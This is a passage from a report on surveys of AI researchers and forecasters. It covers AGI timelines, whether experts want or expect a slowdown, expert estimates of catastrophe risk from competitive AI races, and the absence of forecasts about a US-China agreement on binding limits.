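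None of this shows whose forecast for AGI is most accurate. FRI's experts could be underestimating how well AI will do on tests and still be right about 2050, because a model can pass almost every test and remain unreliable at long, open-ended work. The forecasters who were most accurate about 2025 could be wrong about an intelligence explosion, because it would break from the trends they have followed so far. The AAAI respondents' view of scaling has no score. Building AGI mainly by enlarging the systems of 2025 would refute it, but each year without AGI supports it only slightly.

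### Forecasts of restraint

Researchers have said much more about whether they want a slowdown than about whether they expect one. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Faster was chosen by 34 percent, the current pace by 29 percent and slower by 34 percent. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 percent in a year. Nearly 40 percent of the Cybernews respondents wanted frontier development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey, possibly the same one, favoured slowing or stopping it.

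AAAI's survey came closer to addressing the competition claim but mixed two questions. TechSpot reports that 70 percent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either don't support a halt or believe one would be unenforceable. This would put a researcher who agrees with Hinton's forecast, wanting a halt but expecting rival countries to ignore it, in the same group as one who sees no need for a halt and has expressed no opinion on the forecast.

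Experts have also assessed the dangers of competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. One of the 24 risks considered was that companies or states would race to develop AI and release unsafe systems as a result. The experts gave this risk a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

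The experts also considered a scenario with practical precautions, and their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to between 5 and 10 percent. They evidently think the effects of a race can be reduced. But Saeri and colleagues specified the precautions as part of the scenario, so the answers don't show how likely the experts think governments are to take them, or whether a safer race would be slower.

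Forecasters have asked directly whether current methods are enough, but not whether multimodal training is the best of those methods. Most have assumed an answer to whether AI progress will slow under international competition. AI Impacts sets aside major disruption, AI Futures assumes development at nearly full speed, and Whitfill and colleagues let the user choose how compute changes over time. FRI and Metaculus allow for restraint but do not measure it. None of the results described here includes a probability that the United States and China will agree to binding limits.

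To fill that gap, a survey would have to ask for the probability of an agreement and the expected date of some milestone with and without it. Dates alone would reveal very little. By the formula above, a cap that halved the growth of compute would delay month-long tasks by about 26 months. A forecaster who raised the chance of such a cap from 10 to 20 percent would therefore move the expected date by less than three months, which is too small to notice in a survey whose median moved by five years between rounds.
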